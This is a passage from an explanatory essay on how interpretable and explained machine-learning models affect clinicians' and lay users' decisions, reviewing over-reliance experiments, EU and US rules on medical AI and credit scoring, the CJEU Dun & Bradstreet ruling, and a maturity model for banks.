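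That reply suggests a narrower rule than theirs. The case for an interpretable model is much stronger when its output can end someone's care than when it prompts a person to look again. A false alarm from Sepsis Watch or the Copenhagen system usually leads someone to check a patient who turns out not to need it, whereas a mistake by the pneumonia formula can deprive a patient of necessary care with no one there to notice. Even a warning system can lead to missed care, however, if nurses or dispatchers begin to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is safe.

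## What experiments show people do with transparent and explained models

Experiments with transparent and explained models have to distinguish whether people can predict a model's output, whether they make correct decisions with its help, and whether they trust it. For example, a nurse can know that asthma lowers a model's pneumonia risk score and still make the mistake of sending a patient with asthma home.

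Predicting a model's output is an easy test of interpretability that a clerk with a calculator would pass. Making correct decisions with the model is a harder test, especially when the model is wrong and people have to notice. Such decisions also matter for accountability, because a hospital that defends its use of a model needs evidence that staff make good decisions with it. Trust does not establish any of the three levels, because people can trust a model they do not understand, and someone who comes to understand a bad model should trust it less.

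Over-reliance means following a model's output when it is wrong. Because this is a behaviour, researchers can measure it without asking people how they feel about the model.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public, recruited online, estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model.

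In the first experiment, 1,250 people were split at random into five groups. Four groups saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price, but different presentations of the model. It used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. After ten practice apartments, people with a model went through these steps for each of twelve new ones:

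1. They guessed what the model would predict.
2. They saw its prediction.
3. They gave their own estimate of the price.

Ten of the apartments were ordinary, but the last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced them far too high. One of the two, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms.

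People who saw the two-feature model with its weights best predicted its output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model with hidden weights. Following it more closely would have helped them, because people with a model estimated prices better than people without one, but worse than the model alone.

Seeing the model's weights made people stay closer to its inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment, so they were worse at correcting the error. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, gave much the same results. In both experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output, which suggests that they had too much to take in.

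Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, they warned half of the 800 participants when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the model if they weren't warned. People who were warned corrected the model more, and the weights made no significant difference for them.

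The participants were lay people pricing apartments with one simple model, so doctors might behave differently. The two-feature model may also have seemed crude to participants who could see six facts it didn't use. But the experiments show that people can get better at predicting a model without getting better at catching its mistakes.

The visible weights did help the researchers work out which apartments the model would overprice. A hospital's developers could similarly use the pneumonia formula to find the kinds of patient it would wrongly send home, even if seeing the formula didn't help a busy nurse.

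In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out models' outputs before and after a small change to the input. Participants were less accurate when the calculation involved more operations. This supports Lipton's view that a model's size matters as well as its type, though the experiment did not test whether people made better decisions.

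### Explanations for chest X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations on 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant looked at 80 X-rays. For each one, an AI system suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was present. Of the 80 suggestions, 20 came with a saliency map, 20 with a written explanation, 20 with both and 20 with neither. The researchers chose the cases so that 70% of the suggestions were correct.

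Three radiologists also rated how medically correct each explanation was, which is different from how faithful it was to the model. A sentence can correctly describe a shadow on the lung that the model did not use, and it can attribute the shadow to the wrong disease.

Across all cases, average accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI's suggestion was wrong, people with only the written explanation were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than people with a saliency map, and 7.3 points less accurate than people with both. The written explanations were most misleading when they were medically sound but the suggestion was wrong. In those cases, people agreed with the AI about 10 points more often than they did without an explanation.

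Combining text with a saliency map worked best when good explanations accompanied correct suggestions and poor explanations accompanied wrong ones, with accuracy 6.3 points higher than with no explanation. A hospital cannot count on this match, because it does not know which suggestions are wrong. When the quality of the explanation did not match the correctness of the suggestion, saliency maps alone lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. The study took place online in a single session, so it cannot show whether doctors would learn to use the explanations better over time.

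In 2023, a larger American study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations reveal a biased model. Malcom and Smith describe the 2023 study in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients in real cases of acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Half saw a heat map of the chest X-ray along with the model's output.

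Some of the models were deliberately biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Without a model, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Output only | Output and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. They should have revealed the bias, but they reduced clinicians' loss of accuracy by only about two percentage points, which could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval for their effect ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have restored less than two-thirds of the accuracy clinicians had lost.

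Using these heat maps is harder than spotting snow behind a wolf, which students did in the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues. A clinician has to notice that the bright area covers bone, work out that the model may be responding to age, and recognise this as a reason to doubt the model. The result supports the objection of Ghassemi and colleagues that a saliency map leaves the hardest part of interpretation to the reader.

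Specialists may gain little from saliency maps even when nobody has tampered with the model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The second increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only 15.7% of the studies it covered as having a low risk of bias, so there is little good evidence for or against a benefit.

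Some experiments find a clearer benefit, but their design can exaggerate it. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), all the advice was correct, so someone who accepted every suggestion without thinking would have scored perfectly. Such an experiment can show that explanations make people more willing to take good advice, but not that they help people reject bad advice.

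### Diagnosing with a language model

In Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), access to a language model made little difference to doctors' scores, even though such a model can explain its answers in ordinary words. The trial gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with the model had a median score of 76%, and doctors with only their usual resources had 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

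The form of the explanation may matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan.

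| Advice | Accuracy of the advice | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the top diagnosis | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

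The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct. For the list of five, the column shows how often radiologists chose the top diagnosis when it was wrong.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists notice errors. It helped more than the list did, but radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with almost no explanation. The comparison is also weak, because with 80% accuracy over 20 patients, only four diagnoses were wrong.

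Part of the gain probably came from better advice, since asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made it more accurate. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the reasoning. But when the researchers kept only the patients for whom all three kinds of advice were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning had no significant benefit. That analysis left out many cases where advice could have made a difference, so it does not settle whether the reasoning itself helped.

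Step-by-step reasoning could help people even if it doesn't show how the model reached its answer. A radiologist, for example, can check a statement about a scan against the scan itself, whether or not the model relied on that statement. The reasoning then serves as an argument about the patient and may help the radiologist reach the right diagnosis.

Doctors who know about language models' weaknesses can still follow bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered advice from ChatGPT-4o, while the other half could consult advice with errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases.

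The average score was 84.9% with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. That difference is averaged over all six cases, though the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If it did no harm in the other three, the loss in the cases with errors was about 28 points. Training did not prevent over-reliance, but the trial cannot show whether training reduced it, because every participant had taken the course.

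Most of these trials used written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that few have tested advice given during a consultation, while the doctor is still questioning the patient. Current evidence is stronger for giving clinicians accurate predictions than for adding explanations to those predictions. It gives little reason to expect that an explanation will keep a clinician from being misled by a wrong prediction.

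### Trust and what people do

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) measured trust separately from behaviour. Nine sonographers and an obstetric doctor estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. They first worked alone, then with a model's estimates, and finally with explanations that compared parts of each image with parts of images from the training data.

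| | Alone | With estimates | With estimates and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| "I trust the algorithm", out of 5 | – | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

Reliance was appropriate if a clinician relied on the model when its estimate was closer to the truth than their own, and did not when it was further away. None of the changes in the last column was statistically significant, but with only ten participants the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The task was also unfamiliar, because sonographers do not normally estimate age by eye.

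Individual clinicians differed widely from the averages. When the explanations appeared, one clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some clinicians became less accurate. Neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit, but clinicians who found the explanations helpful were more likely to improve.

Seeing how a model works can also lower trust. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, built a program that judged the mood of a piece of writing, and showed some users how it had scored each word. The scores made the program seem more accurate to some users and less accurate to others. They could reassure users who were surprised by the result, but users who had been satisfied with it sometimes focused on words the program had misjudged. The program was not very accurate, so their loss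 of trust may have been reasonable.

People's preferences are a poor guide to which explanations are safe. Participants in the chest X-ray study by Kayser and colleagues ranked written explanations highest, but these led to the most over-reliance. They also thought the AI with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with written explanations, though both made equally accurate suggestions. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies, mostly interviews and other qualitative research, and found that health workers often mentioned heat maps as a reason to trust and accept AI. But in the Michigan experiment, heat maps did not protect clinicians from biased models.

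### Why explanations can increase over-reliance

*AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (2026) argues that explanations condense a case into a few points, which can encourage people to look for evidence that fits the model's conclusion. Under time pressure, people may then accept the model's framing of the problem and miss its errors.

For example, a nurse who sees a score of 9% explained only by age and low blood pressure might check that both are correct and feel reassured, without asking whether they make it safe to send the patient home. Without an explanation, the nurse might have read the whole record and noticed the asthma.

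One remedy is to have people make their own judgement before they see the model's. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* cites evidence that this can reduce over-reliance. In the third experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they learned about the model. Those who then saw its weights were no worse at correcting its mistakes than those who did not. Making their own estimates may have led people to look carefully at each apartment. They also had their first estimate on the screen when they made their final one, while people in the earlier experiments saw their guess at the model's prediction instead.

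Doctors who judge a case first may ignore good advice as well as bad. Spitzer and colleagues mention research in which suggestions improved diagnoses when doctors saw them before forming their own ideas, but helped very little afterwards. Judging first still seems worthwhile for the pneumonia score, but perhaps not for an alert that only prompts someone to check a patient.

The warning about unusual apartments also worked, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases. Such a model could flag a blurred scan or an impossible blood pressure. It would probably miss the asthma fault, because patients with asthma are common in the records. Nobody could write a useful warning about them without already knowing what the original model had learned.

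### Having to justify a decision

Few experiments reveal much about accountability. None of those described so far varied whether participants would have to defend their decisions to anyone. In the trial with flawed ChatGPT-4o advice, doctors in both groups had to give evidence for and against their diagnoses, and three other doctors scored their answers. The trial therefore does not show whether having to give reasons made the doctors more careful.

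The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick varied accountability in an experiment published in 2000, using an automated aid rather than an explained machine-learning model. People accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions were less likely to miss a problem that the aid had failed to report, and less likely to follow the aid when more reliable information contradicted it.

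This suggests that accountability can lead people to check a model more carefully, as well as giving others an answer afterwards. The effect may depend on which decisions people have to justify. If a hospital questioned nurses only when they overrode the pneumonia score, following it would be the safest choice for them, even when they doubted it. Nurses who also had to explain why they followed the score would have more reason to ask about the asthma. An experiment could test this by giving nurses the same score and explanation and varying only which decisions they must defend.

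## What the law asks for in medicine and credit

The law determines much of what hospitals and lenders must disclose, explain and justify, although a hospital can choose which decisions its nurses have to defend. Some of these rules require people to disclose information about a model without requiring anyone to understand the model.

In the European Union, the main laws are the AI Act of 2024, the medical-device rules and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data. The United States relies mainly on its rules for medical devices and credit.

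| Rule | Duty | Level it mainly requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: instructions | The maker states what the system is for, how accurate it is and when it may fail | Transparency |
| AI Act: logs | The system records events, and the organisation using it keeps the records | Transparency |
| AI Act: human oversight | Trained staff can interpret and override the output | Interpretability |
| AI Act: explanation of decisions | The organisation explains the system's role to the person affected | Interpretability and accountability |
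| EU medical-device law | The maker gives evidence to an assessor and instructions to users | Transparency |
| US exemption for decision support | Clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation | Interpretability |
| GDPR | The lender explains an automated decision and lets the applicant contest it | Interpretability and accountability |
| US credit notices | The lender states its main reasons for a refusal | Transparency and some interpretability |
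| Product liability | The maker pays for harm caused by a defect | Consequences, with or without understanding |

### The AI Act and its new dates

The AI Act's strictest duties concern high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as scoring people's creditworthiness or triaging emergency patients. They also include medical devices that an independent body must assess before sale. The pneumonia model might be high-risk on both grounds if a company sold it to emergency departments, while a program that reads mammograms would be high-risk only as a medical device.

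Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording. A high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers", the organisations that use it, "to interpret a system's output". The system's instructions must cover its purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks. They must include information for explaining its outputs only "where applicable", which seems to allow systems that offer no explanations. Duke's Model Facts sheet might come close to meeting this standard, although the sepsis model it describes was not interpretable.

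The system must also be able to log events automatically, and the hospital or lender must keep the logs for at least six months. Logs can help a patient's family check the data behind a score, but not find out why the score was 9%.

The duty of human oversight comes closest to requiring interpretability. The maker has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. The hospital has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But being aware of over-reliance may not be enough to prevent it, since flawed advice misled even doctors trained to evaluate AI output.

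The rule most likely to expose the asthma fault requires makers to examine their assumptions about what the training data represent and to identify relevant gaps. A careful maker would notice that the records leave out treatment. However, the Act requires makers to write their technical documentation for regulators and assessors, so a doctor might learn of the gap only if the maker mentions it in the instructions.

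Lenders that use credit scores, and public bodies that use most Annex III systems, must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use. They must cover internal governance and complaints in the assessment and report the results to a regulator. Organisations that use an Annex III system to make or assist decisions about people must also tell those people about the system's use.

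Article 86 goes further by letting people ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the main elements of a decision that significantly affects them and of the system's role in it. The right covers most Annex III uses, including credit scoring and emergency triage, but not systems that are high-risk only as medical devices. A woman whose cancer a mammogram program missed would not have this right. Even the pneumonia patient's family might learn only that the hospital sent home everyone below 10%, because the article covers the decision's main elements and does not clearly require an explanation of how the model produced its output.

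Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply to Annex III uses from December 2, 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and to medical devices from August 2, 2028, twelve months later than planned.

Systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, as warning that a hiring system sold before December 2027 might stay outside it indefinitely. A credit-scoring system sold before then could also remain exempt.

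Article 86 took effect on August 2, 2026, the Act's general start date, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces. But the right it grants depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which the EU postponed, and the exemption for existing systems covers the whole Act apart from its bans. Someone refused a loan in December 2026 therefore probably cannot use Article 86 yet.

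The Omnibus also weakened a duty in force since February 2025, which required organisations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Organisations now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. This is easier to prove, but it is weaker evidence of what staff understand.

### Rules for medical software

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since 2021 and does not depend on the AI Act. Makers must evaluate a device clinically, document how they designed and tested it, and monitor it after sale. An independent body checks this work for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The instructions must suit the training of the intended users. However, the regulation gives neither doctors nor patients a right to know why software produced a particular output. Only makers of implants and of devices in the highest risk class must publish a summary of the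 clinical evidence.

The two sets of rules overlap. The Omnibus adds a paragraph, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, that lets the Commission reduce this overlap by limiting some AI Act duties where product law protects people at least as well. The Commission must adopt the details by August 2, 2027. It can limit the maker's duties on data, logs, instructions and design for oversight, but the paragraph does not mention the hospital's duty to appoint competent overseers.

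In American law, interpretability can help exempt clinical software from medical-device regulation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software. Programs that analyse medical images cannot qualify. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026.

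A doctor could review the basis of the five-parameter formula but not of the million-parameter network. If the formula met the other conditions, it could reach hospitals without FDA review, while the network would need authorisation. This difference makes sense only if doctors who can review a recommendation also notice its faults, and the apartment experiments give reason to doubt that they do.

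When the FDA does regulate a model, it requires evidence that the device is safe and effective, not an explanation of each output. In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding transparency principles, which recommend telling users about a model's logic when that information is available. The US also requires model cards for certified health software, though the government has proposed dropping this requirement. It only requires developers to disclose information, and nobody has to check whether users understand the cards.

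### Who pays when a clinician follows a wrong output

Courts in Europe and the United States generally ask whether a doctor took the care that a competent colleague would have taken. Following a model does not excuse a careless decision. If the doctor on duty sent home a pneumonia patient with asthma because of a score of 9%, a court might find that a competent doctor would have worried about the asthma whatever the score. The hospital may have to pay for its employee's mistake, and may itself be at fault if it chose the model carelessly, set an unsafe threshold or gave staff no time to question the output.

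The family could also sue the maker. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. The family would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that the maker was careless. If their claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose evidence in an easily understandable form, while protecting trade secrets. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

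Courts must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family has shown that the defect or link is likely. A network's opacity can therefore help the family's case. The maker can try to rebut the presumption, but it would need to know something about how the network behaves. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to bring fault-based claims over AI systems.

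American patients can also sue device makers, although a 2008 Supreme Court ruling blocks most state-law claims over devices that passed the FDA's strictest review. Most AI devices reached the market through a less strict review, which generally does not block such claims.

On either side of the Atlantic, an insurer could settle the claim without giving the family the explanation that Bovens's definition of accountability requires.

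### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A lender can still automate refusals if this is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it or if the applicant explicitly consents. When the lender relies on a contract or consent, it must let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. People subject to automated decisions can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

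Lenders often buy scores from another company. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in a case about the German company SCHUFA that the company producing the score can itself be making a decision. Mondaq's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that producing a score is an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract.

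The CJEU's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled how much a company must explain about a score it produces. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent even suggested that her credit was very good.

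An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling considered the explanation sufficient. CK went to court again. An expert appointed by that court thought she should receive:

- the personal data used for each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the value assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

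The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

The CJEU ruled on February 27, 2025 that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The complexity of the calculation did not excuse a failure to explain it. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. The explanation must enable people to contest a decision, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

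The court thus distinguished disclosure from understanding, and required understanding. The words "actually applied" also mean, in effect, that the explanation must be faithful. If the real assessment differed from the equally weighted one that CK had received, the company had to explain the difference.

Trade secrets can limit what an applicant sees, but a company cannot decide this alone. It must give the information it considers secret to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case. The same applies to other people's data, such as the scores on the expert's list. The CJEU held that Austria could not have a general rule denying access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A judge may therefore be able to check an explanation that the applicant must take on trust, much as in the sealed-envelope scheme of Kroll and colleagues.

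The ruling came more than five years after an Austrian court first found that CK was owed a better explanation. The GDPR's right is also limited to decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not apply if a bank employee really does weigh each application. Article 86 of the AI Act will cover some of these cases, since it requires only that the decision be based on a high-risk system's output.

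### One refusal, worked through

An invented lender uses this formula to predict whether an applicant will fail to repay a loan:

log-odds of default = −3 + 1.2 (if they missed a payment in the past year) + 0.8 (if they use more than half of their credit limit) + 0.5 (if they have lived at their address for less than two years)

It automatically refuses anyone with a risk above 20%. An applicant with all three features has a risk of 38%. The table shows what would have happened if their record had been different.

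| Change to the record | Log-odds | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | 38% | Refused |
| No missed payment | −1.7 | 15% | Accepted |
| Lower use of credit | −1.3 | 21% | Refused |
| Two years at the address | −1.0 | 27% | Refused |
| Lower use of credit and two years at the address | −1.8 | 14% | Accepted |

If the lender published the formula, that would be disclosure. A statistician could reconstruct the table from it, but most applicants could not, so sending them the formula without an explanation would probably not satisfy the CJEU.

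In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require lenders to notify applicants of a refusal, generally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must give specific reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The reasons must be the main ones and relate to factors the lender actually considered, and the rule makes no exception for complex models.

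This lender could list the missed payment, the use of credit and the time at the address. But according to the official commentary on Regulation B, it does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It could write "length of residence" without stating whether the period was too short or too long. The notice would give true reasons but not their relative importance. The applicant might pay off most of a credit card, apply again and be surprised by a second refusal at 21%.

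The lender would give an understandable reason if it told the applicant that it would have accepted them without the missed payment, and that lower credit use alone would not have been enough. The CJEU said this kind of information might suffice. The applicant can use it to decide what to change or challenge.

To challenge the refusal, the applicant also needs to know which payment the lender means and where to send evidence. If it was a phone bill that they had paid on time, someone at the lender must be able to correct the record and rerun the formula, which would lower the risk to 15%. American applicants can get a free copy of a credit report that contributed to a refusal and dispute errors in it.

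If the applicant really did miss the payment, perhaps because they were in hospital, correcting the data will not help. They need someone with the authority to consider what the formula leaves out. The GDPR lets them ask for human review when the lender relies on a contract or consent. American law gives no such general right for credit decisions, but lenders that use credit histories must consider evidence that a history misrepresents the applicant. In either case, the lender should be able to defend the rule as well as the calculation, for example by showing why a short time at an address predicts default and whether using it unfairly disadvantages some groups.

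### A maturity model for banks

A lender needs procedures and staff to give such answers routinely. *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper for financial regulators, says that the limited explainability of complex models is a significant challenge for financial institutions and regulators. *Beyond the black box* (Solaimani and Long, 2025) combines transparency, interpretability and accountability into one principle, "explicability". It proposes a way for financial institutions to assess their progress and describes how an organisation can improve in each of the three areas.

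Their maturity model borrows five stages from an accountants' privacy model: ad hoc, repeatable, defined, managed and optimised. Its tables leave out the ad hoc stage. The table below gives examples from the version they revised after interviewing experts.

| | Repeatable | Defined | Managed | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Informal practices and little notice to users | Staff can trace how the company uses AI and read impact assessments | Outside audits and public registries | Accreditation beyond what the law requires |
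| Interpretability | No agreed definition, and only basic analysis | Guidelines and training for developers | Experts from several fields review models, with systematic use of tools such as LIME and SHAP | Part of everyday work and monitoring |
| Accountability | Vague roles | An AI officer and a procedure for correcting unjust outcomes | Reasons available on request | An active ethics committee |

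Solaimani and Long argue that the three dimensions support one another rather than forming a sequence. They also argue that not every company needs to reach the highest stage, because the right stage depends on the company's risks and how complex its models are.

Solaimani and Long interviewed 16 people in Britain, the United States, the Netherlands and Sweden: seven from business, six academics and three technologists. The interviews averaged about 45 minutes. Participants first described their own experience, then discussed a definition drawn from earlier research. Solaimani and Long used the answers to confirm, move or add items in the model.

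The interviewees described widely varying practices. One from a commercial bank said the bank explained the model's output on every loan application to both the customer and the staff handling it. Another, in personal banking, said their organisation did not yet let model outputs determine outcomes for customers because it could not be certain the outputs were unbiased. A third said employees in some organisations did not know what AI their organisations had.

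Such evidence can show whether experts find the model sensible and what they think is missing. Solaimani and Long call the model "empirically validated", but they did not use it to rate any banks or test whether banks at higher stages make fewer unjust refusals. They recruited participants through university networks and personal referrals, so the answers cannot show how common any practice is. They also did not interview anyone as a refused applicant, although applicants are the best judges of whether an explanation makes sense to them.

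The law also makes some of the later stages compulsory. Giving reasons on request appears only at the third of the four stages in the table, but the GDPR requires it of any lender that fully automates its refusals, and American lenders must give reasons even when a person makes the decision. A bank at the "repeatable" stage may therefore be breaking the law, even if its risks are small.
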